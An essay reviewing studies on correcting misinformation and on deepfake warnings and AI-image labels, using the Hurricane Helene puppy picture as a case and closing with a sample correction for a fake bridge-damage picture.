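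Some psychologists used to advise against repeating a falsehood in its correction, for fear of making it more familiar. That advice would be hard to follow after a disaster, since a correction has to identify, for example, which bridge it is about. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick (2020), in *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?*, tested the worst case, in which people learn of a false claim only through its correction. Across three experiments with 1,718 people in all, those who learned of obscure false claims this way held no stronger misconceptions overall than people who had seen neither the claims nor the corrections. *Misinformation reminders enhance belief updating and memory for corrections* argues that reminding people of the falsehood actually helps. Neither paper tested striking pictures, which may be easier to remember than an obscure sentence.

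### Warnings on AI-made videos

Platforms usually warn people about AI-made material with a label, which offers no alternative explanation. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested how much people still rely on a deepfake after a warning. A deepfake is an AI-made video of someone doing or saying something they never did. In two experiments, with 175 and 275 people, a fictional local official seemed to admit taking a bribe. In a third, with 223 people, a fictional vegan influencer seemed to confess to eating meat. Before watching, some participants read that the video had "been identified and flagged as a deepfake video".

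The table shows how many people judged the person guilty and cited the video as a reason. Clark and Lewandowsky also filmed real versions with an actor and falsely told some viewers that these were deepfakes.

| | Bribe (second experiment) | Eating meat (third experiment) |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfake, no warning | 87% | 88% |
| Deepfake, with warning | 47% | 56% |
| Real video, no warning | 90% | 83% |
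| Real video, with false warning | 66% | 79% |
| Video with the confession drowned out | 10% | Not tested |

The warning helped a great deal, but about half of the warned viewers still relied on the deepfake (53 percent in the first experiment). Even among people who believed the video was fake, 54, 45 and 50 percent in the three experiments still judged the person guilty because of what it showed.

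These percentages may be misleading because the group who "believed" the warning seems to include people who answered only "maybe yes" when asked if the video was a deepfake. Someone who is unsure can reasonably give a video some weight. Clark and Lewandowsky also acknowledge that using a fictional man, Carter, in a fictional deepfake may have confused people about what counted as evidence, although nobody mentioned such confusion in their written answers.

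The result does not apply directly to disasters. When the confession was drowned out, only 10 percent blamed Carter, so nearly all the belief among warned viewers came from the video. But after a real flood, people who reject a fake picture still have good reason to think streets are under water. An experiment on disasters would therefore need a group that had heard about the flood but seen no picture. Without one, researchers could mistake reasonable belief in the flooding for the picture's continued influence.

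*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) used a setup closer to an anchored fabrication. In each of two experiments, 1,250 people read about a hit-and-run accident, with statements from a witness and the victim's family. Most then saw an AI-generated woman claim that she recognized the driver as a local politician. Within the story, the accident was established but the driver's identity was in doubt.

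A warning that the video was a likely deepfake reduced suspicion of the politician but never removed it. Even with a voiceover saying that the woman had fraud convictions, the warning cut the video's effect by only about half. Spearing and colleagues think this may be because participants had no other driver to suspect. For the same reason, people could keep believing false stories about who caused the explosion at the mall near Kumamoto until investigators offer another cause.

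A fuller explanation might work better than a one-line warning. In *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025), homemade deepfakes gave people false memories of invented political scandals, though not consistently more often than plain text did. A follow-up with 300 people found no lasting measurable change in their beliefs or memories after the researchers debriefed them. But Petrova (2026) reports in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* that, in another study, fact-checks did not repair all the harm to a politician's reputation.

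### What a label changes

*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) tested labels on AI images that journalists or fact-checkers had already found misleading. In two experiments, 7,579 Americans each saw one post, with or without a label. They said how likely they were to share or interact with it, did an unrelated task, and then rated how much they believed its claims.

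On average, labels lowered belief by 0.21 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.25 in the other. A drop of 0.25 would move someone with average belief to about the 40th percentile of people who saw no label. The wording made some difference. In the first experiment, an "AI-generated" label lowered belief by 0.14, while a label that called the image manipulated lowered it by 0.27. In the second, a label that called the image both AI-generated and potentially misleading lowered it by 0.34.

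Labeling the post "AI-generated" had hardly any effect on whether people said they would share it. The drops were 0.04 and 0.07, and either could be due to chance. Some participants said they hadn't noticed the label at first, and even more people might miss it in a busy feed.

Every picture in these experiments was misleading, so participants were always right to lower their belief. The AI-sharpened photo of the American pilot in Kuwait could have carried the same label, although the scene was apparently real. When a label names only the tool, readers can't tell from it which part of a post to stop believing.

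### The girl with the puppy

After Hurricane Helene in 2024, X users added a Community Note saying that the picture of the crying girl and her puppy was probably AI-made. OPB reports that some people who had shared it, including Senator Mike Lee of Utah, deleted their posts. Amy Kremer kept hers up, saying that she didn't care where the picture came from and that "it is emblematic of the trauma and pain people are living through."

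There is a reasonable case for Kremer's position. The flood had hurt real people, and even Full Fact's *Image of distressed child holding puppy amid flooding appears AI-generated* (2024) mentions at least 100 deaths in North Carolina. People have long used paintings and novels to express real suffering through invented characters. If she shared the picture to mourn, her belief that children were suffering was true, and learning that this child didn't exist gave her no reason to change it.

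Langdon, Helgason and colleagues argue in *It's not literally true, but you get the gist* that people tolerate and spread statements they know are false partly because they believe the gist, meaning a statement's general meaning as distinct from its literal details. In Civil Beat's *Why voters often defend political misinformation* (2024), researchers describe surveys of more than 3,900 American voters, who often recognized that a politician's claim lacked evidence but approved of it anyway if they thought it conveyed a deeper truth.

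The defense is weak because the picture's gist depended on who posted it. 404 Media's *Hurricane Helene and the ‘Fuck It’ Era of AI-Generated Slop* argues that people who knew the image was fake used it to suggest that the Biden administration had failed the victims. Digital Camera World quotes the columnist Buzz Patterson, who captioned it "Our government has failed us again." Children did suffer in the flood, but neither that fact nor a picture of an invented girl shows whether the government failed them.

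Defending only the gist of a claim also makes it harder to test because, as IEDP's *The spreading of nuanced truth* points out, general claims are harder to falsify than specific ones. The picture of the girl and her puppy looked like a photograph. The art historian Ara Merjian, quoted by OPB, thought a fake picture of Taylor Swift endorsing Trump would have caused no scandal as a drawing in a comic. A drawing of the girl could have expressed the same grief without leading anyone to think a photographer had met her.

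Sharing an AI-generated picture is defensible when people openly present it as an illustration, but not when they use it to blame somebody. A fact-check that only identifies the image as AI-generated doesn't address the blame. Fact-checkers would also have to check what the caption claims about the government's response.

### When a correction damages the true part

Warning people about false information can also make them distrust accurate information, which is called the tainted truth effect. In one example from the table of deepfake results, Clark and Lewandowsky wrongly warned people that the real bribery video was a deepfake, and the share who judged Carter guilty because of it fell from 90 to 66 percent. With the video about eating meat, the share fell only from 83 to 79 percent, and the false warning didn't reliably make people think that video was fake.

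Doubt can also spread from flagged material to the material around it. In the hit-and-run experiments, people who had read the warning about the video also rated the separate voiceover introducing the witness as less reliable. Wittenberg and colleagues cite research in which people rated headlines labeled "AI-generated" as less accurate, whether true or false, because they assumed AI had made up the whole story.

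Fake pictures of a disaster circulate alongside true reports of it, so a verdict of "FAKE" on the picture of Black River Hospital could also make readers doubt other reports from Jamaica. None of these experiments measured that effect, but it would be easy to test. Researchers could show people a fake picture of a damaged building after a real storm, give them either "This is fake" or a more precise correction, and then ask separately about the building and the storm. A good correction should lower belief in the false detail without changing belief in the storm.

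Labeling only some fakes may also lead readers to assume that a post without a label has passed a check, which is known as the implied truth effect. Fact-checkers can't solve this by warning about everything, because general warnings that deepfakes exist often reduce trust in all content, according to the research that Spearing and colleagues review.

Some fact-checkers already affirm the true part of a claim when they correct it. The headline of O'Rourke (2024), *Recent hurricanes devastated U.S. communities, but this isn’t an authentic photo*, confirms the disaster before rejecting the picture of the girl. But PolitiFact's one-word rating above it is "False", so a reader who sees only the rating misses the distinction.

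### A sample correction

The evidence suggests a correction for the Lancaster picture that starts with the earthquake, names the bridge, gives the engineers as the source before their finding, and explains why the trains stopped. It should also admit what nobody knows. Half an hour after Network Rail learned of the picture, a fact-checker couldn't yet deny the damage, but could have published this:

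> An earthquake of magnitude 3.3 shook Lancashire at 11:23 last night. A picture online seems to show part of Carlisle Bridge in Lancaster missing. Nobody has confirmed any damage, and an earthquake this weak is very unlikely to break a railway bridge. Network Rail has stopped the trains as a precaution while engineers inspect the bridge. We will update this post when they report.

After the line reopened at about 2 a.m., the same post could have read:

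> Last night's earthquake in Lancashire was real, but Carlisle Bridge is not broken. Network Rail's engineers inspected it and found no damage, and trains are crossing again. Services had stopped because a false picture seemed to show part of the bridge missing. We don't know who made the picture or whether they used AI. We haven't checked reports of damage elsewhere.
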